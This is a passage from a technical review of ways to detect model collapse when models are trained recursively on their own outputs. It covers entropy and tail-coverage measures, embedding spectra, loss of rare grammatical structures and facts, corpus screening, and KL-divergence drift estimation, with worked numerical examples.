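McCabe and colleagues tested a refined version on five models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters and four sets of questions. They measured error against an estimate from 100 samples weighted by the model's own probabilities. Their version had the smallest error in all 20 combinations of model and question set. On biomedical questions, the mean squared error fell from 1.64–2.04 to 0.69–0.83, but the typical error on a single question was still 0.8 to 0.9. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) proposed a related correction and found the largest gains at the smallest sample sizes.

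### Image models that begin to copy

In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (NeurIPS 2025), Shi, Wu and colleagues linked falling data entropy to a specific failure. They trained chains of diffusion models, which generate images by turning random noise into a picture step by step. Each model had about 16 million parameters and was trained from scratch, the first on between 1,024 and 32,768 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection and each later one on images generated by the model before it.

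In the chain that began with 32,768 photographs, the early models produced new images, but within several generations the models could only copy their training data. Shi and colleagues measured this with a generalisation score, the average distance from each generated image to the nearest training image, using features extracted by a separate vision model. The score fell almost exponentially, though more slowly in chains that started with more data. When a chain started with 1,024 photographs, even the first model copied its training data. Duplicates appeared and diversity declined in these chains, but image quality did not noticeably worsen, because copies of real photographs look like real photographs.

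Nobody can estimate the entropy of images by counting, because almost no two are identical. Shi and colleagues used the Kozachenko–Leonenko estimator, which infers how crowded the data are from the distance between neighbours. For N images described by d numbers each, with ε(x) the distance from image x to its nearest neighbour,

Ĥ = (d/N) Σ ln ε(x) + ψ(N) − ψ(1) + ln c_d

where ψ is the digamma function and c_d the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. If N and d stay fixed, only the first term can change.

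The estimator detects tight clustering even when variance rises. For example, four points on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 3 are each 1 away from their nearest neighbour. Moving them to 0, 0.1, 3 and 3.1 reduces that distance to 0.1 and lowers the entropy estimate by 2.30 nats, although the variance rises from 1.25 to 2.25. The generated images similarly gathered into many tight clusters while their variance decreased only slightly. However, the estimate depends on the vision model that supplies the features, and a single exact duplicate sends it to minus infinity, because the duplicate's nearest-neighbour distance is 0 and ln 0 has no finite value.

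Across all dataset sizes and generations, data entropy and the logarithm of the generalisation score had a correlation of 0.91. Data variance had a much weaker relationship with the score. Runs on photographs of faces, and runs that accumulated data instead of replacing it, fell close to the same line. Another advantage of data entropy is that a developer can measure it before training the next model on the data.

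The correlation probably overstates how well one quantity predicts the other. Both are computed from nearest-neighbour distances in the same feature space, and both decline from one generation to the next, so the points are not independent. The paper mentions no repeat runs, sets no alarm threshold and reports no false-alarm rate. It gives good evidence that entropy is a sign of copying, but it does not establish how early the warning would come.

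Shi and colleagues then tried to slow the decline by selecting training images for high entropy. Their greedy method starts with a random image and repeatedly adds the candidate farthest from those already chosen, until the training set is full. They judged the results by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID means a closer match. In one comparison, data accumulated across generations but the training set stayed the same size, and FID at the eighth generation was 75.7 with random selection and 44.7 with greedy selection.

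Some of that gain may have come from real data rather than from entropy itself. On the face photographs, the greedy method filled 65% of the eighth training set with real images, compared with 12.5% under random selection, because real images lay at the edges of the clusters. Real data does not explain the gain in the replacement runs, where every candidate was synthetic and selection still raised the generalisation score. Generating more candidates does not by itself explain the benefit either, since training on all of them gave an FID of 49.5, compared with 38.2 when the method kept 80%. Keeping only 20% gave a worse FID of 56.0 because the model had too little data.

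Raising entropy helped here, so entropy was more than an indicator. But a developer who selects data to keep entropy high can no longer treat high entropy as independent evidence that the self-training loop is healthy.

### An entropy alarm for language models

In the preprint *Silent Collapse*, Zhang tested entropy as a warning sign of collapse in language models. The title refers to a period in which a model's predictions narrow while its usual test scores hold steady or improve. In the main experiment, Zhang trained a small language model on TinyStories in five separate runs and measured its average next-token entropy on 2,000 fixed prompts. Zhang counted a drop below half the starting entropy as a warning, and counted a run as collapsed if perplexity on real text rose above five times its lowest value so far and stayed above that level.

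The median alarm came at generation 4 and the median collapse at generation 6. The published spread contradicts Zhang's report that the alarm came first in all five runs. The middle half of the alarms ran from generation 4 to 6, and the middle half of the collapses all fell at generation 6, so in at least one run the alarm must have come in the same generation as the collapse or later.

The rule was also looser than a single entropy threshold. Where entropy was "ambiguous", Zhang let a second signal, the change in the model's internal representations between generations, determine when the alarm was raised. The planned share of synthetic data also rose by 25 percentage points each generation and reached 100% at generation 4, so the median alarm came just as real data disappeared from the mixture, a point the developer knew in advance. Versions of the paper differ on whether tail coverage,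 a measure of how well rare cases survive, is a robust precursor. The second version lists only entropy and the change in representations as robust, and treats the loss of rare cases as supporting evidence in some settings.

A second experiment used GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter OpenAI model, on the WikiText-2 dataset. The table gives most of the results for an unregulated loop and for one that kept 10% real data in the mixture. Each column appears to come from a single run.

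| Generation | Entropy, unregulated | Perplexity, unregulated | Entropy, 10% real data | Perplexity, 10% real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 25.7 | 2.15 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 74.7 | 1.79 | 33.6 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 102.5 | 1.87 | 33.3 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 130.0 | 1.98 | 31.9 |
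| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

Zhang presents the unregulated run as a clear case of entropy falling before perplexity rises. The calculations below apply the alarm rule from the TinyStories experiment to the table. They are this report's own interpretation and do not appear in the preprint.

In the unregulated run, entropy first drops below half its starting value, a threshold of 1.74, at generation 4. Perplexity is by then 2.2 times its minimum of 23.0. It passes five times the minimum, the TinyStories definition of collapse, at generation 7, so an alarm set at the entropy threshold gives three generations of warning. If failure instead means twice the minimum, the alarm gives no warning. Perplexity had already started rising at generation 3, before the alarm.

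The run with 10% real data also fell below 1.74, at generations 2 and 3. It then recovered, and by generation 10 its perplexity was slightly lower than at the start. Perplexity never exceeded 1.3 times its minimum, so the alarm was false under either definition of failure. A rule requiring two consecutive alarms would still have produced this false alarm. Requiring three would have avoided it but delayed the correct alarm in the other run until generation 6, one generation before the fivefold rise.

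Lowering the alarm threshold to 45% of starting entropy would have caught the failing run without flagging the recovering one, although that threshold is chosen with both outcomes known. Entropy in the recovering run never fell below 48% of its starting value, while in the failing run it dropped from 61% to 36% between generations 3 and 4.

Neither the level of entropy nor its rate of change reliably distinguishes the failing run from the recovering one. The failing run had an entropy of 2.12 at generation 3, just before its perplexity doubled, and the recovering run had 2.10 at generation 9. Perplexity was lower in the failing run, at 25.2 compared with 30.4. The largest fall in entropy in a single generation, from 3.48 to 2.15, occurred in the recovering run, perhaps because it switched to mostly synthetic text at once while the other phased it in.

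A third run, in which a controller adjusted the share of synthetic data, stayed above the threshold and did not collapse. The three runs therefore gave one correct alarm, one false alarm and one case where there was correctly no alarm. That is far too few to estimate how often an alarm would be correct.

### When falling entropy is healthy

Learning often lowers entropy. A model that has learned a country's capital should no longer spread its probability over five cities, and filtering wrong answers out of a training set lowers data entropy by design. In the unregulated GPT-2 run, entropy fell by a quarter over the first two generations while perplexity on real text improved from 30.9 to 23.0.

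In reinforcement learning, falling entropy has accompanied both improving and stalled performance. Wu and colleagues found that answer entropy fell and accuracy rose in every combination of model and benchmark they compared. *ERR+* (2026) reports that Agarwal and colleagues improved reasoning accuracy by minimising entropy alone, and that Cui and colleagues found entropy collapse alongside a plateau in performance.

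Training can raise a model's accuracy on a single attempt while reducing the number of questions it can solve in many attempts. Wu and colleagues also gave models up to thousands of attempts per question and recorded whether any succeeded. ProRL solved 36 questions that its base model never solved, but failed on 163 that the base model could solve. On a task about counting legs, ProRL was right on 28% of questions with one attempt, compared with 4% for the base model. With 1,024 attempts, the base model reached 40% and ProRL only 30%. ProRL's training rewards came from checked answers, so a loop can lose the ability to solve some questions even when its evaluator has the correct answers.

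Entropy also falls on questions a model gets wrong. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) sampled 256 responses per question from two small Qwen2.5 models before and after reinforcement learning. Answer entropy fell at every level of difficulty, including on questions the base model almost never solved. On harder questions, the trained model often converged on a wrong answer. Without some known correct answers to check against, a developer cannot distinguish this kind of convergence from useful learning.

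Comparing entropy with performance on real text gives a partial check. If a model's confidence is justified, its average next-token entropy should equal its average loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. The starting GPT-2 model came close, with an entropy of 3.48 and a loss of ln 30.9 = 3.43, although the two figures may come from different samples of text. By generation 4 of the unregulated run, entropy was 1.25 and loss was 3.91, so the model had become far too confident. But checking this gap would not have prevented the false alarm, because at generation 2 the gap was 1.80 nats in the run that recovered and only 0.50 in the run that failed.

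What a fall in answer entropy means also depends on the kind of question. A fall is desirable on arithmetic, but on prompts such as "continue this story" it means the model is writing fewer different stories. If a probe set mixes the two, average entropy can decline only modestly while variety disappears from the answers to open-ended prompts. Reporting entropy separately for each kind of question would reveal this and takes no extra work.

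### When high entropy is misleading

A model that gives equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens has the highest possible entropy for that vocabulary, 10.8 nats, but its predictions reflect nothing about language. In the earlier example of one common sentence pattern and 100 rare ones, replacing each rare pattern with a different nonsense string of the same frequency would leave entropy unchanged at 0.79 nats.

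Partial versions of this happen in real loops. In Shumailov and colleagues' experiment, later generations produced a growing tail of sequences that the original model would never have written, and such a tail can raise entropy while the text gets worse. Developers can also raise entropy directly by choosing unusual training examples. Shi and colleagues caution that their own greedy selection can widen the distribution too much, increasing its variance with each generation. They therefore offer a gentler filter, which accepts any image farther than a set distance from those already chosen and lowers that distance whenever a full pass leaves the training set incomplete. In the runs on face photographs that replaced all data each generation, the gentler filter produced a better FID than the greedy one.

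## Loss of rare words, facts and structures

Entropy and perplexity weight every item by its probability, so a rare item barely affects them. Suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 words of human text. A sample of 1,000 words has a 37% chance of missing it, yet it contributes only −0.001 ln 0.001 ≈ 0.007 nats to the entropy. If a later model gives the word a thousandth of its former probability, the average loss on real text rises by only 0.001 × ln 1000 ≈ 0.007 nats, which raises perplexity from 30.0 to 30.2.

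The risk of losing a rare word grows with each generation. Suppose a word starts at a frequency of one in 1,000, and every model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training sample. If each model passes on 1,000 words, the word has vanished with probability 73% by the fifth generation and 84% by the tenth. With 10,000 words per generation, the probabilities fall to 4% and 18%. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, likewise find that forgetting is slow for simple distributions when samples are large. Even with larger samples, however, rarer words face the same risk.

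Rare items do not always disappear first. Zhang also tested an image classifier that learned from its own labels for 25 generations. Entropy fell before performance visibly declined, but in many runs the loss of rare cases came later. The training loop sharpened the labels, which lowers entropy even before sampling eliminates anything.

### Coverage and accuracy by frequency

Tail coverage is the share of a fixed list of rare items that still appears in a model's output. A researcher compiles the list from human data before self-training starts, draws the same amount of text from each generation and counts the items that occur at least once. Even a perfect model can score below 100%, because a sample can miss rare items by chance. If the list has 100 items, each with a probability of 1/1000 per draw, a perfect model covers about 63 of them in 1,000 draws, give or take 5. If every item became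 half as likely, the model would cover about 39. With 10,000 draws, the same halving would only reduce coverage from about 100 items to 99. A larger sample therefore reduces noise but can hide a decline until the items are almost gone.

*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B on real clinical text, then training later generations only on synthetic text. By generation 4, discharge instructions mentioned rare findings such as masses, nodules and fractures less often, and two document collections contained fewer distinct medical terms. Meanwhile, the models became more confident in their own text.

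Coverage records only whether an item appears, so a model could keep naming a rare disease while attaching it to the wrong symptoms. To detect such errors, researchers can group test questions into bands according to how often their subject occurs in human data and report accuracy for each band. Suppose 90% of questions concern common subjects, 9% uncommon ones and 1% rare ones. If accuracy rises from 80% to 82% on common subjects but falls from 60% to 58% on uncommon ones and from 40% to 10% on rare ones, overall accuracy still rises from 77.8% to 79.1%. A 1,000-question test would include only ten rare questions, so the initial 40% accuracy would have a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Using 200 rare questions would reduce it to about 3.5 points.

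Synthetic data can also help with the rarest cases. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026), real case reports covered 3.5% of the diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million. Adding synthetic cases based on the diseases' observable features raised coverage to 32.84%. Accuracy rose most, by 7.31 percentage points, in the group of diseases with the least real data. This was not a self-training loop, and the disease features grounded the synthetic cases in something other than the model's own output patterns.

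### The spectrum of an embedding matrix

Coverage and frequency bands require a list of what to look for. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, a preprint, propose a measure that needs only the model's outputs. They give every generation the same prompts, sample several responses to each and convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The encoder that does this never changes and produces m = 384 numbers per response. Placing the embeddings side by side as columns gives a matrix M, from which they form the Gram matrix

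G = M Mᵀ

This has 384 rows and columns however many responses there are. Its eigenvalues λ_i, known together as its spectrum, measure how strongly the responses extend along each of 384 perpendicular directions. The main quantity is the log-determinant:

log det G = Σ ln λ_i

The logarithm makes weak directions count as much as strong ones. For example, two directions with eigenvalues of 100 and 1 have a log-determinant of 4.61. If the second eigenvalue falls to 0.01, the sum of the eigenvalues drops by only 1%, but the log-determinant falls to zero. Gu and colleagues add a small number, δ = 0.001, to each eigenvalue so that the result stays finite if a direction disappears.

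To save computation, they embed only n_A of the n responses, which gives a smaller sum G_A. Two diagnostics then bound the log-determinant of the full set from above. The first assumes the worst about the responses left out. If no embedding has a squared length above ρ, the missing responses can add at most β = (n − n_A)ρ to any eigenvalue, so

log det(G + δI) ≤ Σ ln(λ_i(G_A) + β + δ)

where I is the identity matrix. Subtracting m ln(β + δ), the value of this ceiling if the observed responses contributed nothing, leaves the first diagnostic:

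Σ ln[1 + λ_i(G_A)/(β + δ)]

The second diagnostic assumes that all responses are independent draws from one distribution. The full log-determinant then exceeds that of G_A by about m ln(n/n_A). As an upper bound this holds only with high probability and up to an unknown constant, but the constant cancels when a later generation is compared with generation 0. Correcting for sample size gives

log det(G_A + δI) − m ln n_A

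The second diagnostic is far more sensitive. If β is 1,000 and one eigenvalue falls from 1 to 0.01, the first diagnostic drops by about 0.001 and the second by about 4.5.

Gu and colleagues tested both on OPT-125m with 1,000 short passages of software documentation. In each of 50 generations, the model continued the real passages, and the next model trained only on the continuations. One run reset the weights to those of the original model before each generation's fine-tuning, and the other kept the previous generation's weights. The table shows the change from generation 0 to generation 50.

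| Diagnostic | Weights reset | Weights inherited |
|---|---|---|
| First (worst case) | −142 | −2.4 |
| Second (independent draws) | −151 | −1,537 |

Averaged over 384 directions, the second diagnostic implies that a typical eigenvalue shrank by about a third in the reset run and about 55-fold in the inherited run. The runs also differed in how long the models trained. By the end, the inherited model had made 250 passes over tiny corpora, while each reset model had made five. A run that inherited weights but trained on fresh human text would show how much of the contraction came from prolonged fine-tuning alone.

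Gu and colleagues interpret a fall in the second diagnostic while the first stays flat as a sign of early collapse. They attribute the flat first diagnostic to the generous allowance for missing responses and to a few dominant directions growing stronger. It is unclear why, with the same allowance, the first diagnostic fell by 142 in the reset run, where the responses had contracted much less.

In the inherited run, the second diagnostic also fell well before repeated phrases became strongly concentrated in the text. This is some evidence that it can give early warning, but Gu and colleagues defined no point of failure or alarm threshold, and neither run was a healthy control. The measure can also miss a lost fact, because a response with the wrong date may have nearly the same embedding as one with the right date.

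### Structures that decline while averages rise

Most average measures of writing get worse when variety is lost, but some improve during self-training. The preprint *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It* (Liu, 2026) followed five models with 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters from generation 0 to generation 10. Each generation wrote 3,000 texts of 256 tokens, and the next trained for one pass on those texts alone. Before the runs, Liu ranked 17 features of English by structural depth, the number of nested grammatical dependencies each one needs. The word "however" has a depth of 0, a passive or a question has a depth of 2, and a subjunctive has a depth of 3. The table shows the main changes for GPT-2, the smallest model.

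| Measurement on GPT-2's output | Change by generation 10 |
|---|---|
| Connectives such as "however" and "moreover" | +126% |
| Hedges such as "perhaps" | +44% |
| Question marks | −92% |
| Parentheses | −57% |
| Passive voice | −56% |
| Subjunctives | −53% |
| Average depth of sentence trees | +45% |
| Average word length | +25% |
| Distinct words per 100-word window | +10% |

The last three rows are common measures of complexity, and they suggest that the writing became richer. Liu attributes this to sentences becoming long chains of loosely joined clauses, which deepen the tree without the nesting that passives and embedded questions need. The sampling settings also penalised repetition, which may account for some of the extra word variety. GPT-2's perplexity on its own text also appeared to improve, falling from 41.2 to 13.1.

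Features with greater structural depth tended to decline faster. Across 17 features in each of five models, the rank correlation between depth and rate of decline was 0.54 (95% interval 0.43 to 0.63). These 85 data points are not independent, because each feature appears five times, but averaging each feature over the models gives a similar correlation of 0.66. For GPT-2 alone the correlation was 0.37, which could be chance (p = 0.14). When GPT-2 trained on fresh human text at every generation, the correlation was 0.04.

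"Disappearance" describes GPT-2 better than Pythia-2.8B, the largest model. Pythia-2.8B had the strongest correlation, 0.71, but its depth-2 features fell by only 3% on average and its subjunctives rose by 4%. Its surface markers rose by 345%, so the deeper structures declined mainly relative to those markers.

Liu argues that depth predicts these losses better than rarity, but the features are too common to properly test whether random sampling causes losses by omitting rare items. Even subjunctives, at about 0.24 per 1,000 tokens, should occur about 180 times in each generation's training text, so random omission cannot explain why their number halved. A model's biases and sampling settings can evidently make a structure less common even when the sample is almost certain to include it.

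Three more GPT-2 runs of six generations gave correlations of only 0.09 to 0.18, and Liu advises against using the pattern as an early warning in a single short run. Tracking individual features may work better. Passives in GPT-2's output declined by about 8% per generation in the loop, while the fastest decline of any feature in the human-text control was about 2%. The control gives some idea of normal variation, but one run of each kind is not enough to set a threshold.

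### Fluency outlasts facts

A model can keep its grammar and format while its answers become wrong. Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, repeatedly fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on mixtures of Wikipedia text and the model's own continuations. After each round of fine-tuning, they asked it 500 questions from five subjects in MMLU, a test of general and academic knowledge.

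A 15-generation experiment with synthetic training data showed three stages. At first the model answers as well as before. In the second stage, accuracy falls but the answers remain confident and well formatted. In the third, the model stops following instructions and accuracy approaches chance. The second stage began late with 25% synthetic data, but with 100% it began early and led to the third stage. When asked what motivated the Spanish in the Americas, the model in the 25% run initially gave the right answer with a probability of 0.999, but by generation 10 it gave a wrong one with a probability of 0.982.

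Measuring fluency on the model's own text would miss much of this. In the fully synthetic run, perplexity on that text stayed stable from generation 5 to generation 10, while perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text climbed. An automatic score for agreement with the reference answers even rose late in the run, because long stretches of gibberish happened to share words with them.

Some of the apparent loss of knowledge may be a loss of ability to handle the prompt. On the same US history questions with 50% synthetic data, accuracy collapsed around generation 6 with worked examples in the prompt and around generation 8 with a short-answer prompt. The size of these effects is uncertain because the plotted accuracies are below 35%, while the text gives averages of 41% to 72%. Keisha and colleagues did not sort the questions by frequency, so their experiment does not show whether rarer facts failed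 first.

Training on text related to the subject slowed the loss in a test of one small model on one subject. Accuracy on questions about world religions fell by 0.84 percentage points per generation with general Wikipedia text and by 0.05 with passages chosen for that subject.

### Screening an unlabelled corpus

A developer who trains on scraped text may not know which parts came from earlier models. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, proposes using three statistics to screen the corpus before training. The first is lexical diversity, the number of distinct words relative to the total. The second is how steeply the frequency of words and short phrases falls from common to rare. The third is how much three small language models disagree about the probability of the text, since such models tend to agree more on generated text than on human text.

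They combine the statistics into a vector f and measure its distance from clean human text with mean μ and covariance Σ:

s = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

If the three statistics were uncorrelated and were 1, 2 and 2 standard deviations from normal, the score would be √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3. The score ignores the direction of each deviation, which could be useful here because Myakala and colleagues expect lexical diversity to fall in synthetic text, but it rose in Liu's GPT-2 run.

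The area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 for text from four small generators. When none of the three scoring models came from the generator's own family, the range was 0.82 to 0.96. Each comparison used only 12 human and 12 generated documents per class and two random seeds, so small differences mean little.

The false-alarm rate depended heavily on how Myakala and colleagues set the threshold. They aimed to flag 5% of clean text, but a threshold based on 15 reference documents flagged 21% of encyclopedic, legal and clinical text. Resampling from a separate pool of 100 documents brought the rate to between 4.4% and 6.7% in all six domains. However, they used template text for every domain except source code, and a simpler statistic in place of the three scoring models. They do not report how many contaminated corpora the corrected threshold would catch. None of their synthetic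 text came from a recursive loop, so the results concern generated text in general rather than collapse.

They also tried deleting the highest-scoring parts of a small corpus that was 70% synthetic and contained eight documents stating invented facts. A model trained on the remainder recalled the facts equally well until they deleted 75% of the corpus. At that point the filter, which was meant to prevent the loss of rare information, had removed two or three of the fact documents, and recall fell from 100% to 75% with one source of synthetic text and from 88% to 63% with the other.

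### When a loop should lose rare items

Human text contains typing errors, corrupted characters and false claims, many of them individually rare. Removing them lowers entropy and tail coverage, just as losing valid rare items does. Suppose a list of 1,000 rare items contains 600 valid ones and 400 errors. A useful filter that removes 5% of the valid items and 90% of the errors shortens the list by 390 items, and so does a damaged loop that loses 39% of both.

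| | Useful filter | Indiscriminate loss |
|---|---|---|
| Valid items remaining | 570 | 366 |
| Errors remaining | 40 | 244 |
| Coverage of the whole list | 61% | 61% |
| Coverage of valid items | 95% | 61% |
| Valid share of the items that vanished | 8% | 60% |

Coverage of the whole list is the same in the two cases, so it cannot distinguish them. The Gram matrix and SynthSentry's statistics cannot reliably distinguish them either, because they contain no information about whether a text is correct. Removing the errors from the list before measuring coverage does distinguish them, as does measuring accuracy on rare questions with verified answers.

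The last row suggests that a developer who has no verified list could have a person check a small random sample of the vanished items. If a loop loses rare items indiscriminately, valid items make up the same share of the losses as of the original list. In a sample of 50, the checker would expect to find about 4 valid items after the useful filter and about 30 after indiscriminate loss.

The model's own confidence is a risky substitute for that checker. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, a theoretical NeurIPS paper, derives conditions under which a model can avoid collapse by filtering its outputs by confidence, even with no real data. In practice, this presumably works only if confidence tracks correctness. The wrong answer about the Spanish, which had a probability of 0.982, would pass most such filters, while a correct but unfamiliar fact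 might be removed.

A model may also retain an item that no longer appears in its ordinary output. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' image models stopped generating glasses but could still reconstruct them from a photograph. Prompting a model directly about a missing item shows whether it has lost the item or only stopped producing it unprompted.

There is no correct frequency for questions, passives and other structures. A developer can compare how often they appear in the model's output and in human writing of the same kind, but whether a decline matters depends on the model's purpose. Losing question marks may be harmless in a model that writes encyclopedia articles but serious in one that tutors students.

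## Drift between generations

Coverage and accuracy on rare items show what a model has lost from a chosen list, while drift measures how far its whole distribution has moved. Step drift is the distance between consecutive generations, for example D(p_t‖p_{t−1}), where p_t is the distribution of generation t. Cumulative drift is the distance between the current generation and a fixed reference p_0, which can be the starting model or human text.

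KL divergence can be computed in two directions for each comparison. D(p_0‖p_t) is large when the current model rarely produces output that is common in the reference, and it becomes infinite when some of that output disappears, as in the earlier example of a vanished case. D(p_t‖p_0) averages over what the current model produces, so it is large when the model often produces output that the reference would rarely or never produce. If half of a model's output becomes nonsense that the reference never writes, and the rest stays in proportion, D(p_t‖p_0) is infinite while D(p_0‖p_t) is only ln 2 = 0.69 nats. A developer needs both directions to detect both kinds of damage.

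### Small steps that add up

Suppose a model's outputs follow a normal distribution whose mean stays at zero while its variance shrinks by 10% per generation. For two such distributions with variances v₁ and v₂,

D(N(0, v₁)‖N(0, v₂)) = ½ [v₁/v₂ − 1 − ln(v₁/v₂)]

The table starts from a variance of 1 and measures step drift as the divergence of the new generation from the previous one.

| Generation | Variance | Step drift | D(original‖current) | D(current‖original) |
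|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.0027 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.0027 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.0027 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.0027 | 2.56 | 0.61 |

Step drift never changes, because it depends only on the ratio of the two variances, which is the same at each step. A developer who monitors only step drift therefore sees a flat line. The drift is also small enough to be hard to detect, since fitting normal distributions to 1,000 samples from each of two identical models would give about 0.002 nats through sampling noise alone. Meanwhile, the share of outputs more than two standard deviations from the original mean falls from about 5% to about one in 100 million.

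Adding up the steps also underestimates the drift. Twenty steps of 0.0027 nats total 0.054, less than a tenth of the cumulative drift in either direction. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, so 20 equal steps along the same path produce roughly 400 times the divergence of one step. Xie and Hu describe a mixed loop as safe only when the synthetic share stays low enough to control drift between generations. The example shows that limiting each step is not enough to control cumulative drift if the steps all point the same way.

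The choice of distance matters too. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the example, the root-mean-square version is 0.65 after 20 generations and cannot exceed 1, even as the variance goes to zero. *Context Collapse* reports similar behaviour when each generation refits a normal distribution to samples from the last. The Wasserstein distance settles in almost every run, but the variance still goes to zero unless the sample size grows faster than linearly.

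A refitted normal distribution also drifts because its mean is slightly wrong. With n samples, the errors in the mean and the variance each add about 1/(2n) nats per generation. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* proves that the two contribute equally to the total information loss, and describes the shrinking variance as more dangerous because it causes no obvious shift. A developer who compares only average outputs would miss the shrinkage.

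### Estimating drift from text

Nobody can compute the exact KL divergence D(p‖q) between two language models p and q, because the sum runs over every possible text. Researchers estimate it by drawing texts from p, computing the log-probability of each text y under both models, and averaging the differences ln p(y) − ln q(y).

This estimate is correct on average but noisy. In the earlier example, a construction's share falls from 10% to 1%, a divergence of 0.144 nats. The estimate averages 2.303 for each sampled text with the construction and −0.095 for each text without it. A sample of ten texts has a 35% chance of not containing the construction at all, and the estimate is then −0.095, although a true divergence cannot be negative.

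In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025), Amini, Vieira and Cotterell reduce the noise by using the full list of next-token probabilities. They calculate the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position in a sampled text and add up the results. The total cannot be negative, and its variance is never higher than the simple estimate's. They compared GPT-2 models before and after training to write positive film reviews, using 512 prompts. Both estimates averaged 6.76 nats, but with one text per prompt the standard deviation was 0.16 for the simple estimate and 0.11 for theirs. A widely used alternative, which adds a correction to keep every term non-negative, averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. It became unstable when a sampled text was far more likely under the original model than under the trained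 one.

It also matters which model generated the texts. According to PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the documentation for a version of that alternative, the estimate is unbiased only if the tokens came from the first model named in the divergence. On other text it still returns a non-negative number, but that number doesn't estimate the KL divergence in either direction.

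The prompts must stay fixed because drift varies between tasks. Suppose a model has drifted by 0.1 nats on arithmetic prompts and 2.0 nats on story prompts. A probe set with equal numbers of each gives an average of 1.05 nats. If the developer later uses 80% arithmetic prompts, the average falls to 0.48 although the model has not changed. Text length also affects the measurement, because the divergence of a whole text adds up over its tokens.

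The reference must stay fixed for the same reason. If the developer in the normal example replaced the reference with the current model every five generations, D(current‖reference) would never exceed 0.06 nats, however far the model had moved.

Human text can serve as a reference even though nobody knows its true probabilities. A model's average loss on human text equals the entropy of that text plus D(human‖model). The entropy is unknown but constant, so any rise in loss is a rise in cumulative drift. The loss of Gerstgrasser and colleagues' smallest model rose from 1.82 to 2.91 under replacement, so the model drifted 1.09 nats per token further from its original data. D(human‖model) therefore cannot give early warning of rising perplexity on the same text, because the two are the same measurement on different scales.

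### Entropy and drift as one piece of evidence

Falling entropy and rising drift can look like two independent warnings when both come from sampling. Suppose the next model exactly copies the proportions p̂ in a sample of n outputs from the current model p. The identity that explained why small samples understate entropy now describes a real loss. Averaged over samples, it becomes

H(p) − E[H(p̂)] = E[D(p̂‖p)]

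The expected loss of entropy therefore equals the expected step drift. In the earlier example with one common sentence pattern and 100 rare ones, a generation of 1,000 sentences loses 0.057 nats of entropy on average and diverges from its source by the same average amount.

Counting the same evidence twice can badly inflate confidence in an alarm. In the earlier base-rate example, 46% of the detector's alarms were correct. If a developer treated entropy and drift as two independent detectors of that quality, they would estimate a 93% chance of collapse when both raised an alarm. If both signals come from the same sampling error, the chance is much closer to 46%.

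Under pure resampling, the same equality holds over any number of generations because the expected proportions never change. The expected drifts of the individual steps therefore add up exactly to the expected cumulative drift, D(p_t‖p_0). In the shrinking normal distribution, cumulative drift in that direction was more than 11 times the sum of the steps. A large gap between cumulative drift and the sum of the steps suggests a systematic change rather than random sampling error.

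For a new model q of any kind, the full relation is

H(p) − H(q) = D(q‖p) + Σ [q(x) − p(x)] ln p(x)

The last term is zero on average under pure resampling. It is positive when the new model shifts probability toward outputs that were already likely under the old model, as in sharpening. In the normal example, entropy falls by 0.053 nats per generation, of which step drift accounts for 0.003 and the last term for 0.050. This kind of narrowing is therefore much easier to see in entropy than in step drift.

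Entropy estimated from a small sample falls short by about (K − 1)/2n nats, where K is the number of categories and n is the number of samples. By the resampling identity, this shortfall is also the noise floor for any drift estimate based on counts. For 50 categories and 1,000 samples, the floor is 0.025 nats, nine times the drift from one generation to the next in the normal example. It roughly doubles if the developer must estimate both distributions from samples. The developer can measure the floor directly by comparing two samples from the same model.

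### When a fall in drift is the alarm

Large drift seems dangerous, but Zhang treats a fall in step drift as the warning. Zhang's statistic uses a model's representation of a prompt, the list of numbers in its second-to-last layer. Averaging the representations of all the prompts in a fixed probe set gives one vector z_g for generation g. The statistic is

S_g = (1/W) Σ ‖z_{g−k} − z_{g−k−1}‖² / (‖z_{g−k−1}‖² + ε)

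where the sum runs from k = 0 to W − 1, W is the number of recent steps in the average, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If z moves from (3, 4) to (3, 5), for example, the squared distance is 1 and the earlier vector's squared length is 25, so that step contributes 0.04. Zhang's reasoning is that successive models become more alike as their outputs narrow, so S_g falls.

*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) interprets a related measurement in the opposite way. It finds the main directions in which representations of each generation's training code vary, compares them between generations, and treats a large distance as a sign that recursive training has shifted them.

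The two readings are compatible because step drift measures how far the model moves in one generation, while cumulative drift measures how far it has moved in total. Suppose a model covers half of the remaining distance to a collapsed state in each generation. Its first three steps cover 50%, 25% and 12.5% of the original distance, so step drift falls as cumulative drift approaches its maximum. Step drift can therefore be large at the start of a collapse and small near its end.

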